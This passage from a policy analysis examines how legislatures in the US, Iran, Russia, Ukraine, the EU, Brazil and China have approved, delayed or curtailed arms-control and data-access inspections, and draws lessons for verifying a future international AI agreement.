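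A review law could still help an AI agreement by giving sceptical legislators a vote without requiring them to support the deal. Some who would never vote for an agreement with China might be content to vote against it and lose. But the agreement would begin with a recorded majority against it, as the Iran deal did.

### Speed and durability

Governments can bring an agreement into effect much faster without a treaty vote. Iran and the other parties concluded their nuclear deal on 14 July 2015, and by January 2016 Iran had dismantled enough equipment for sanctions relief to begin. The US Additional Protocol, by contrast, took more than ten years from signature to entry into force. AI developers would replace their chips and models several times in that period, so the rules could be obsolete before inspections began.

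But if a president makes a deal alone, the next president can end it the same way. The sanctions waivers lasted only a few months at a time, and the president had to keep renewing them. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He needed no vote in Congress, because Congress had never repealed the sanctions laws. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. Its parliament later cut back the inspections.

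The Review Act had given Congress a chance to respond before this. Every 90 days, the president had to certify that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was justified. Trump refused to certify in October 2017, which opened a 60-day period in which Congress could restore sanctions through a fast-track procedure. Congress did not use the procedure. The act gave senators who wanted to keep the deal no way to block a withdrawal. In June 2026, one of the senators who had proposed the act said that a president has to submit a deal with Iran to Congress, but not a refusal to make one (Congressional Record, 2026).

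The Iran deal might have ended early even as a treaty. George W. Bush took the United States out of the missile defence treaty in 2002, and Trump took it out of the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a vote in Congress, although the Senate had approved both treaties overwhelmingly. Still, the United States stayed in each of those treaties for about 30 years, and in the Iran deal for less than three. Part of the reason is probably that the treaties had more support at the start. Presidents use weaker forms of agreement when they lack the votes for a treaty, and the opposition that denies them those votes can win the next election. Republicans opposed the Iran deal almost unanimously in 2015, and the next president was a Republican.

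A partner such as China would know that an American promise backed by only one political party might last only until the next inauguration. It would have reason to offer only steps it could reverse just as quickly, such as notices and data exchanges, and to withhold the designs of its own monitoring devices. The agreement would then be narrower even before any vote in Congress.

A domestic statute protects verification from a change of president better than the form of the agreement does. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to order companies to report on AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If Congress had required the reports by statute, companies would have owed them until Congress repealed it, although an unwilling administration might have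 done little to enforce it. Congress could also require by statute a chip registry set up under an AI agreement. A president could then leave the agreement and stop sharing the registry with other governments, but American owners would still have to register their chips, and a later president could resume the checks without recounting them all.

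## How Iran's parliament cut back nuclear inspections

Iran's parliament has cut back inspections that were already running, whereas the US Congress mostly restricted them before they began. It did so through laws passed in December 2020 and the summer of 2025, both of which left the IAEA knowing much less about Iran's uranium. It is harder to tell how far parliament made these decisions itself, because the Supreme Leader, a cleric who serves for life, has final authority over nuclear policy.

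### A protocol Iran never ratified

The IAEA has had two levels of access in Iran. Under a safeguards agreement in force since 1974, its inspectors count nuclear material at the sites Iran declares. The Additional Protocol would also let them look for work that Iran has not declared. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003, after exiles had revealed secret nuclear sites. It agreed to apply the protocol without waiting for parliament, which has never ratified it.

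The government was therefore granting the wider access voluntarily and could withdraw it without formally breaking a treaty. In November 2005 parliament passed a bill requiring the government to withdraw it if the IAEA sent Iran's case to the UN Security Council. The agency's board reported Iran to the council in February 2006, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad immediately ended the voluntary measures. Inspectors went on counting declared uranium, but for the next ten years they could do little to check whether Iran was hiding more.

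Iran agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to apply the protocol again, and did so from January 2016. The deal let Iran wait until October 2023 to seek its parliament's ratification, when the American president was also due to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions laws. The deal collapsed before then.

In June 2015, parliament passed a law limiting what Iran's negotiators could concede in the nuclear deal, and some members later threatened to block the finished agreement. According to *Iran's New Nuclear Law* (Khalaji 2020), Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei then sent word that he wanted it approved quickly. Parliament authorised the deal in less than 20 minutes, before some members had read it. The same vote replaced the June law.

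### The law of December 2020

After Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits on uranium enrichment, but the government did not restrict inspections. On 27 November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist whom Western governments regarded as the former head of Iran's nuclear weapons research. Iran blamed Israel. Four days later, parliament passed a bill to expand enrichment and reduce inspections.

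*Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, a translation by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, gives the law's terms. Iran's atomic energy organisation had to produce at least 120 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. After two months, the government had to stop all inspections beyond the basic safeguards agreement unless the other parties to the deal normalised banking with Iran, removed every obstacle to its oil sales and let it bring the proceeds home at once. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

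The government opposed the bill. President Hassan Rouhani said it would harm diplomacy, and Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif said the government had lobbied against it but would obey it, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. The bill also needed approval from the Guardian Council, a panel of 12 clerics and lawyers that can veto any Iranian law. The council approved it within a day but extended the deadline from one month to two.

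Even two months was too little time to meet the conditions. The sanctions that hurt Iran most were American, so the European parties, China and Russia could not remove them. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, only 34 days before 23 February, when the government was due to end the extra inspections.

The law also contained a clearer procedure for stopping inspections than for restarting them. If the other parties lifted the sanctions, the government had to send parliament a report for two committees to assess, but no article specified when the inspectors would regain access. In an explanatory note, which the IAEA published as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran assured the agency that the measures were reversible.

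### Cameras without viewers

On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that the measures it would stop included the Additional Protocol, the long-term presence of inspectors, modern monitoring equipment and the extra checks on enrichment (IAEA 2021). Iran would also stop applying a rule known as modified Code 3.1, which obliges a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The agency objected that Iran could not change this rule on its own because it was part of the arrangements under the safeguards agreement (IAEA 2021), but Iran stopped applying it.

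Two days before the deadline, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached a compromise with Iran in Tehran. The two sides described it in the *Joint Statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) as a temporary technical understanding, "compatible with the Law", that would last up to three months.

Cameras would keep recording at Iran's nuclear sites, but Iran would store the recordings and inspectors would no longer see them. Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The Iran Primer reports that Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would otherwise delete them. The government could argue that it was obeying parliament, since inspectors were getting nothing beyond what the safeguards agreement required. The IAEA still had a chance of later obtaining the recordings from the months it had missed.

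The IAEA wanted the recordings to preserve what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment are. Without that record, returning inspectors can count what they find, but they can't be sure that nobody removed anything while they were away.

Many legislators were furious. On 22 February Mojtaba Zolnour, chair of parliament's national security committee, called the arrangement "an insult to the parliament", bne IntelliNews reported. Members voted 221 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to send a complaint to the judiciary, according to Iran News Daily's *IAEA-AEOI Agreement, Clear Violation of Law*. They wanted the courts to annul the arrangement. Iran International's *Iran's Parliament Rejects Fresh Nuclear Co-operation Agreement With IAEA* reported that a spokesman for the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates security policy, replied that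 the arrangement did not breach the law. Khamenei told the two sides to settle their quarrel, praised the law and called for its precise implementation. The arrangement stayed in place, and on 24 May the IAEA and Iran extended it by a month, according to the IAEA (2021).

The recordings covered only part of what inspectors had lost. Since 23 February the agency had received no data from its online enrichment monitors or electronic seals, according to a May 2021 IAEA report described by The Independent. Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but they could no longer get in every day on request. CBS News reported that they could only estimate the size of Iran's uranium stockpile.

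The extension expired in June 2021. In September, Iran let inspectors service the cameras and change the memory cards, which stayed in Iran under joint seals. In June 2022, the IAEA's board criticised Iran over old traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras without parliament needing to pass another law. Iran had not handed over the recordings either, so the agency could no longer establish how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had built.

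### The law of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board censured Iran. Israel began bombing Iran the next morning, when inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States joined the attack on 22 June.

On 25 June, parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that 221 of the 223 members present voted in favour, while Shafaq News' *Iran approves law to halt IAEA cooperation* (2025) reports a unanimous vote with 221 members present. The Guardian Council approved the law the following day, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July.

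The 2020 law had stopped only voluntary measures. The 2025 law also suspended cooperation under the safeguards agreement itself, which Iran has a treaty duty to apply. According to Shafaq News, the suspension would last until three conditions were met:

- full guarantees of Iran's sovereignty and territorial integrity
- full guarantees for the safety of its nuclear scientists and facilities
- a guarantee of its right to enrich uranium

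The IAEA could not meet any of these conditions itself, because it does not control the Israeli or American armed forces and cannot decide which states may enrich uranium. Iran would judge whether the conditions had been met. Its atomic energy organisation would report on them, and the Supreme National Security Council would approve the report. The government also had to report on progress to parliament and the council every three months.

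This clause took the decision to resume inspections away from parliament. The president chairs the Supreme National Security Council, whose members include the speaker of parliament, military commanders, ministers and representatives of the Supreme Leader. The council's decisions take effect only when the Leader confirms them.

The last IAEA inspectors left Iran on 4 July. Eight days later, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi announced that Iran would still cooperate with the agency. The Supreme National Security Council would consider each request separately, according to JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns*. Araghchi also warned that inspectors at the bombed sites could face radioactive material and unexploded munitions.

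### From the Cairo understanding to the 2026 war

The IAEA regained some access that summer, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, neither of which the attackers had bombed. On 9 September 2025 Araghchi and Grossi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections might resume elsewhere. They did not publish the text, and Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, notes that they described it differently. Grossi said it gave a clear understanding of inspection procedures. Araghchi said they still had to discuss the nature of the access, which would depend on reports Iran had yet to issue. Britain, France and Germany complained that the agreement set no dates for visits to the bombed sites.

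Those three governments had already begun to restore UN sanctions on Iran, using a procedure in the 2015 deal that no other country could block. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement. In November, after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution, Iran declared the agreement over.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. In June, during talks on ending the war, US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return. AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry denied this the next day and said it had no plans for inspections of the damaged facilities.

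Iranian officials then cited the law repeatedly. On 1 July the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said on television that parliament and the Supreme National Security Council had ruled out access to bombed sites "under any circumstances". He added that the council decided how much access to grant and had allowed it only at Bushehr and the Tehran reactor, according to ANI's *Iran Denies IAEA Access to Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

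In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said his organisation took parliament's law as its standard. He said the IAEA could not ask to visit attacked sites until there was an approved protocol for inspecting them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*, a Turkish news report. According to a Chinese report of the same remarks, Yicai's *伊朗官员：对所有遭袭核设施检查须经伊朗议会批准* (2026), he said such visits need parliament's legal approval.

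In November, Iran gave the IAEA a different reason, saying it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks. It said it would resume its safeguards duties once "legal and actual conditions" allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Ten days after that report, a senior lawmaker called the agency's request to visit the bombed sites "entirely unreasonable" and without legal basis, Iran's state broadcaster reported in *Tehran rejects IAEA's 'entirely unreasonable' inspection of bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

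Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi had told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. His is the better legal argument, because Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it suspend inspections by passing a law, and a state cannot normally use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty. However, inspectors still do not have access to the bombed sites.

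The biggest gap in the IAEA's knowledge concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Iran could turn into weapons-grade material fairly quickly. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, so by mid-November 2026 it had missed about 17. Davenport reports that Iran probably moved the uranium into tunnels at Isfahan before American strikes hit the entrance. According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge for a year and a half.

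The bombing caused this gap by stopping inspections before parliament voted, and the 2025 law has helped prolong it. The 2020 law is more responsible for another gap. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran had kept applying modified Code 3.1, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it, and inspectors might have seen it before the war.

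The table shows how the inspectors' access shrank.

| Date | How Iran cut access | What inspectors lost | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | President's order, following the 2005 bill | Visits beyond declared sites | Routine inspections of declared sites |
| February 2021 | 2020 law | Protocol visits, early notice of new plants, daily access to enrichment plants, data from monitors and seals | Routine inspections, and a chance of getting the recordings later |
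| June 2022 | Government decision | Cameras installed under the 2015 deal | Routine inspections |
| July 2025 | 2025 law, after the bombing | All inspections at first, and the bombed sites ever since | Visits that the Supreme National Security Council allows, mainly to Bushehr |

### Did parliament bind the government or give it cover?

Iranian officials have often told foreigners that parliament's laws leave them no choice. If they are right, parliament constrains the government independently, much as the US Senate does. But the laws might have given the leadership a legal excuse to do what it already wanted.

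The events of 2020 and 2021 are the best evidence that parliament can bind a government. Rouhani's government had exceeded the deal's enrichment limits for well over a year without cutting back inspections, and it lobbied against the bill. Once the bill became law, the government ended the wider access on schedule. Rouhani's chief of staff, Mahmoud Vaezi, said the government was "duty-bound" to implement the law (IRNA, *Tehran to end IAEA Additional Protocol on February 23*, 2021). The law also shaped the compromise with Grossi, because any arrangement had to be compatible with the government's obligations under Iranian law (IAEA, 2021). In July 2021, shortly before leaving office, Rouhani blamed the law for preventing an agreement to lift sanctions.

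However, parliament could not have done this against Khamenei's wishes. The Supreme Leader appoints half of the Guardian Council, which approved the 2020 bill within a day. Khalaji, writing just after the vote, called the law "as much theater as reality". He argues that Khamenei often let parliament and the president clash in public because it weakened both and spared him responsibility if a policy failed. Iran's note to the IAEA supports part of this account. The government had opposed the bill, but Iran described the law in the note as a calibrated reaction to American policy and part of a broader strategy. The government was now using the law to bargain abroad.

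Khalaji also expected Khamenei to avoid irreversible steps, and doubted that the law's passage meant Khamenei was determined to carry it out. The first prediction held up better, since the camera compromise kept the inspections partly recoverable for a time. But Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, and it also stopped applying the protocol.

In 2015 parliament gave way as soon as Supreme Leader Khamenei intervened. In February 2021, 221 members voted for legal action against the camera arrangement, but the arrangement continued. There is no clear case of parliament keeping a restriction in place after Khamenei wanted it lifted. The most plausible conclusion is that parliament had his consent when it bound the president in 2020.

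The 2025 law looks more like political cover for the government than a constraint on it. The government did not resist the law, and after the bombing it had its own reasons to keep inspectors away. Parliament gave the power to resume inspections to a council whose decisions need the Leader's approval. Ten days after Pezeshkian signed the law, Foreign Minister Araghchi was already describing exceptions, and he then negotiated the Cairo agreement without a vote in parliament.

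Even so, a law passed as political cover can later constrain the government. In a commentary for the Stimson Center, an anonymous analyst in Tehran argued that putting the suspension into law made Iran less flexible, because any concession would now need parliament's approval. According to Shafaq News, however, the law requires only the council's approval. Still, the leadership would have to declare publicly that Iran's sites and scientists were safe, which would be hard while Trump was threatening new strikes. Legislators could also use the quarterly reports to attack any concession.

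Officials also have reasons to exaggerate the constraint. If Yicai reported Eslami correctly, he was claiming a veto for parliament that the law, as Shafaq News described it, had given to the council. Ghalibaf, the speaker, faced criticism at home for taking part in the talks with the United States, and citing the law helped him show that he had conceded nothing. This probably helps less abroad, because foreign governments that think Iran's leadership can have the law changed at any time have little reason to lower their demands.

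### What carries over to AI inspections

The wider inspections in Iran were easy to stop because parliament had never ratified the protocol that allowed them. In 2006 and 2021 the government withdrew the access the protocol gave inspectors and could still say it was honouring its safeguards agreement. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if it made some checks binding and left others voluntary. Suppose two states had to let inspectors count their chips but shared logs of their computing jobs voluntarily. If relations soured, a legislature could end the log sharing without putting the state in breach.

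Ratification would help, but it would not guarantee access. Iran's parliament suspended the country's safeguards agreement after 51 years in force. The binding agreement did last longer than the protocol, since parliament suspended it only after a war, whereas the protocol ended over a sanctions dispute. One country's record can't show how much of the difference was due to ratification, because the basic inspections were also less intrusive and so easier to tolerate.

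A short break in access could do more damage to AI verification than to nuclear inspections. Inspectors returning to a uranium plant can weigh the material and estimate how much the plant could have produced, but counting the chips in a data centre does not show how their owner used them during the break. A developer can finish a large training run in a few months, so one could go undetected even in a gap as short as the three months in the original camera agreement.

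The camera arrangement suggests a partial remedy. A state that had suspended inspections could keep recording its workloads and store the logs at home. It could also send inspectors the cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues propose, so that inspectors could later detect changes to the logs. Legislators might accept this more easily than inspector access, because no secrets would leave the country. But the state could still delete the logs, as Iran threatened to do with its recordings, and the other side would learn only that something was missing.

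Both Iranian laws also followed attacks. Parliament passed the 2020 bill four days after Fakhrizadeh's killing and the 2025 law 12 days after Israel began bombing. Iran's note to the IAEA explaining the 2020 law cited the killing and sabotage at Natanz, but more than two years of renewed sanctions also contributed. In 2025 lawmakers accused the agency of helping to prepare the attack and voted to suspend cooperation, though Iran published no convincing proof of this. Many Iranians also resented the agency's failure to condemn the strikes.

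AI inspectors could easily come under similar suspicion. They would learn where a country's largest data centres were, how they were powered and perhaps how they were protected. If saboteurs or hackers then struck one, legislators would ask whether the inspectors had helped, and the inspectors might be unable to prove that they had not. Requests to return could add to this suspicion. Eslami argued that the United States and Israel wanted inspectors in the bombed sites to see what their strikes had achieved. A chip count after an attack on a data centre would similarly show the attacker how much computing power had survived.

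Iran's parliament also made both suspensions conditional. Conditions can help an agreement pass, because sceptical legislators may accept inspections more readily if they know inspections will stop when the other side breaks its promises. Conditions can also give negotiators time. The two-month deadline in the 2020 law let Grossi arrange the camera recordings before access ended, whereas the 2025 law took effect at once and left no time for a similar arrangement.

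In 2020 Iran's parliament set conditions for continuing inspections. Outsiders could observe whether these were met, as with unrestricted oil sales, but the governments it addressed couldn't meet most of them in time. In 2025 it set conditions that only Iran could declare satisfied. A legislature could make either mistake with AI. It might order inspections to stop unless a rival lifted its export controls on chips within 60 days, although the rival's government might need a vote in its own legislature to do so. Or it might demand a full guarantee that no one would ever steal a model's weights, which no inspectorate could give.

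## How legislatures elsewhere have acted on inspection agreements

Russia's parliament delayed ratifying START II for years, although President Yeltsin wanted it approved. In 2023 it voted without dissent to suspend New START at President Putin's request.

### Russia's Duma, before and after Putin

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry several warheads, which were the core of the Russian arsenal. It would also have let each side carry out new inspections, including of the other's heavy bombers. The US Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, did not approve it until April 2000.

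Many members of the Russian Duma refused to vote for START II until the government produced a plan to maintain and pay for the country's nuclear forces until 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000). Others objected to American missile defences or to NATO's expansion. Western air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999 each delayed a vote that had seemed imminent.

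Elections in December 1999 gave the Kremlin a friendlier Duma. Vladimir Putin, then president-elect, attended the debate, as Lambroschini (2000) reported in *Russia*, and the Duma approved START II by 288 to 131. The ratification law, which the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000) reproduces, required the government to report every year on the nuclear forces and both sides' compliance. It listed an American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, as a reason for Russia to leave START II. It also barred the government from exchanging ratification documents until the United States had approved several 1997 agreements that clarified the ABM Treaty.

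START II never took effect because the Duma made it conditional on US ratification of the 1997 agreements, which changed the missile-defence rules. Clinton never sent those agreements to the Senate, where they had little chance. Jesse Helms had demanded a vote on them in order to defeat them. No version of the package could therefore pass both legislatures. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it. START I's inspections continued, so the two sides lost only the inspections that START II would have added.

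The condition also suited Putin, who was resisting American attempts to amend the ABM Treaty. Yeltsin's parliament had refused to act, but the demands of Putin's parliament matched his own. Bleek noted in *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (2000) that ratification put extra pressure on Washington.

By 2023 the Duma no longer resisted the president on arms control. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia would suspend New START, and the next day both houses passed the necessary law, which let the president alone decide whether to resume. The law ended the regular exchange of data about each side's forces. Inspections had already stopped, because Russia and the United States had paused them in March 2020 during the pandemic and Russia had refused to restart them in August 2022. New START expired in February 2026 without another inspection.

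That October the Duma voted 415 to 0 to withdraw Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it had approved in 2000. The upper house agreed by 156 to 0. Putin had suggested the step two weeks earlier, saying that Russia should mirror the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running.

By the end of 2023, Russia had no working inspections under a treaty that was in force, while monitoring still worked under an unratified one. This suggests that, for an AI agreement, whether chip counts and log checks are actually happening matters more than the treaty's formal status.

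### Ukraine's price for START I

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental missiles and 1,240 warheads for them. In May 1992 its government signed a protocol in Lisbon that made it a party to START I. Article V of the protocol also committed it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. President Leonid Kravchuk urged parliament, the Rada, to apply START I to the whole arsenal. On 18 November 1993 the Rada voted 254 to 9 to approve the treaty with a much narrower scope, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine OKs Nuclear Arms Treaty but Limits Its Scope* (1993).

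START I required the Soviet Union to eliminate 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads. The Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993) decided that Ukraine had to eliminate the same shares of what it had inherited, which came to 63 missiles and about 520 warheads. It also declared that Article V of the Lisbon Protocol did not bind the country, and it forbade the government to exchange ratification documents until other countries had met certain conditions. These included security guarantees from the nuclear powers, money for dismantling, compensation for the material in the warheads and new terms for financing START I inspections.

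The vote delayed Ukraine's own disarmament and also the American and Russian inspections that the US Senate had approved in 1992. Russia's parliament had already decided that Russia would not exchange ratification documents until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1996).

In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a joint statement under which Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations in return, and Russia and the United States would give Ukraine security assurances. On 3 February the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine lifted its reservation on Article V and ordered the exchange of documents. In its resolution, the Rada described the new terms as helping to fulfil the November conditions, so members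 did not have to admit a retreat. START I took effect in December 1994, on the day Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

It is unclear how much Ukraine gained from the Rada's conditions. Ukrainian officials had wanted $2.8 billion, and Washington had offered $175 million. The joint statement kept Washington's figure but made it a minimum, according to the Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*. The fuel was a clearer gain, but Russia and Ukraine had been discussing compensation before the vote. The Rada had asked for security guarantees but got assurances that did not promise military help. Russia broke those assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. Legislators are likely to bring this up if their country is asked to give up an advanced AI capability in return for another state's promises.

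### The European Parliament and bank-transfer data

The closest precedent for giving foreign officials access to commercial data comes from counterterrorism rather than arms control. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over messages stored on a server in the United States. In January 2010 SWIFT reorganised its network and began keeping much of its European traffic only in Europe, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the European Union to keep its access.

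EU governments approved an interim SWIFT agreement with the United States on 30 November 2009, one day before a new EU treaty gave the European Parliament a say, according to Parliament's Greens/EFA group. They began applying it on 1 February 2010 without a parliamentary vote. Ten days later Parliament refused its consent by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, leaving the agreement without legal effect (European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement*, 2010). Members objected to weak privacy protection and to how little Europe got in return, and some plainly resented the timing. A motion to postpone the vote had failed by only 15 votes, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*.

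American access to the financial messaging data stopped for six months. The two sides signed a revised agreement on 28 June, and Parliament approved it on 8 July by 484 to 109, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *In decision hailed by US President, Parliament approves Swift II* (2010). The table lists the revised agreement's main rules, taken from the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010).

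| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Request | The Treasury must say which data it needs and why, and ask for as little as possible. It may not ask for payments within the Single Euro Payments Area. Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that each request meets these rules before SWIFT complies. |
| Transfer | SWIFT sends the data itself and keeps a log. |
| Search | An analyst needs existing evidence that links the person to terrorism, and must record it. Data mining is forbidden. |
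| Oversight | Independent overseers, one of them appointed by the European Commission, can watch searches as they happen, question them and block them. |
| Storage | The Treasury keeps the data apart from other databases and deletes whatever it has not extracted within five years. |
| Review | Both sides review the system regularly, with two data protection authorities on the EU team and a random sample of searches. The Commission reports the results to Parliament. |
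| Redress | People of any nationality can ask for their data to be corrected or erased, and can challenge the Treasury's decisions under American law. |

Europol's check and the Commission's overseer were the most important additions. The Treasury had already promised the five-year limit and the ban on data mining in 2007. Parliament did not get everything it wanted. The Treasury still receives data in bulk and searches it in Washington, and the Commission later decided not to build the European system that might have replaced these transfers.

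The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) shows how the checks worked between December 2018 and November 2021. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches, and the overseers examined all of them within one working day. They questioned 697 and blocked 114. The blocked searches, about one in 260, had search terms that were too broad. The Treasury passed on no results until the overseers had finished. Europol checked 33 requests, taking an average of two days for each.

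Europol's role drew more criticism. In 2011 its own data protection watchdog complained that nobody could verify whether the first American requests complied, because they were too abstract and relied too much on information that Europol's staff had received orally. Europol also benefits from the programme by receiving many of the resulting leads. But by 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor had concluded that Europol "manages well" its checks, according to Statewatch's *European Data Protection Supervisor*.

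The European Parliament had less influence over the TFTP agreement after consenting to it. In October 2013, after leaks suggested that the US National Security Agency was tapping SWIFT directly, members voted 280 to 254 to ask for the agreement's suspension (European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement*, 2013). Parliament cannot start a suspension itself, so the vote was not binding, and the Commission left the agreement in force. The agreement has renewed automatically every year since 2015 without a new vote. Iran's parliament, by contrast, never ratified the Additional Protocol and could still pass a law ending its use.

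The SWIFT model would transfer quite well to the logs of AI data centres. Inspectors could state a reason for each query, such as an unexplained jump in a site's power use, and an overseer could refuse queries that extended to customers' files. Legislators who feared searches without specific grounds could point to the SWIFT system, which has handled tens of thousands of searches. Inspectors could run their queries where the logs are stored, so they would not need bulk transfers like SWIFT's.

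But it would be dangerous to let an AI developer's own overseers block searches, as SWIFT's can. That power does little harm at SWIFT, which has no reason to protect terrorists. An AI developer may have something to hide, and its overseer could block the query that would expose a forbidden training run. Somebody independent of the developer would therefore have to decide disputed queries quickly. The EU's overseer also needs American approval and a security clearance, and Washington and Beijing would find it much harder to vet each other's overseers.

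### Brazil: what its Congress did, and what its government did

Brazil is one of the few countries with a uranium enrichment plant and no Additional Protocol. No Brazilian government has signed the protocol, so Congress has never had the chance to approve or reject it.

Brazil's Congress has mostly approved nuclear inspections, though slowly or with comments attached. In December 1991, Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement that put their nuclear material under the joint supervision of the IAEA and their own agency, ABACC. Argentina's Congress approved the agreement in 1992, while Brazil's was still considering it (Redick 2017), and it took effect in March 1994. In 1998, Brazil's Congress approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the understanding that the nuclear powers would move to eliminate their weapons, according to the Brazilian government's *Defense White Paper*.

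The Brazilian Congress's clearest refusal was of a draft agreement with the United States that would have let Americans protect their own technology at the Alcântara rocket launch site in northern Brazil. The Rio Times' *Committee Approves Agreement Between Brazil and USA on Use of Alcântara Base* reports that Congress rejected the draft on the ground that it violated national sovereignty, and approved a renegotiated version only in 2019.

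Brazil's government imposed the limits on nuclear inspectors. In 2004 it refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying that it had to protect industrial secrets. After months of argument, the agency agreed in November that inspectors would see the pipes and valves but not the other centrifuge parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The civilian company running the plant could not look inside the centrifuges either, because the navy had developed them and supplied them as sealed units.

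In December 2008 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva approved Brazil's *National Strategy of Defense* by decree. It ruled out any addition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Diehl and Fujii, in *Brazil's New National Defense Strategy Calls for Strategic Nuclear Developments*, read this as a settled decision against the Additional Protocol. Weeks later the United States, which had just ratified the protocol, urged Brazil to do the same. Brazil did not, which counts against the argument that American membership persuades others to join.

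An AI company might offer inspectors an arrangement like the one at Resende, with full access to the cables and power supply around a sealed rack of chips. Inspectors at Resende can tell whether uranium is missing by measuring what goes in and what comes out. But inspectors who measured a sealed rack's power use and network traffic would learn how much work the chips did but not what kind.

### China, where treaties wait

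In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies major treaties. It has about 170 members, meets roughly every two months and acts for the full congress, which sits only once a year. A 1990 law lists the treaties it must ratify, including political treaties, those on borders or extradition, and any that conflict with Chinese laws. The foreign ministry, usually with the other ministries concerned, sends the text to the State Council, China's cabinet, which submits it to the Standing Committee. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself.

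An incident channel could probably stay below this level, but data-centre inspections could not because they would conflict with laws on state secrets and with the Data Security Law of 2021, which bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without permission.

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress can move fast. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, four months before the US Senate voted. China was also the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in 2002, although its version was narrow.

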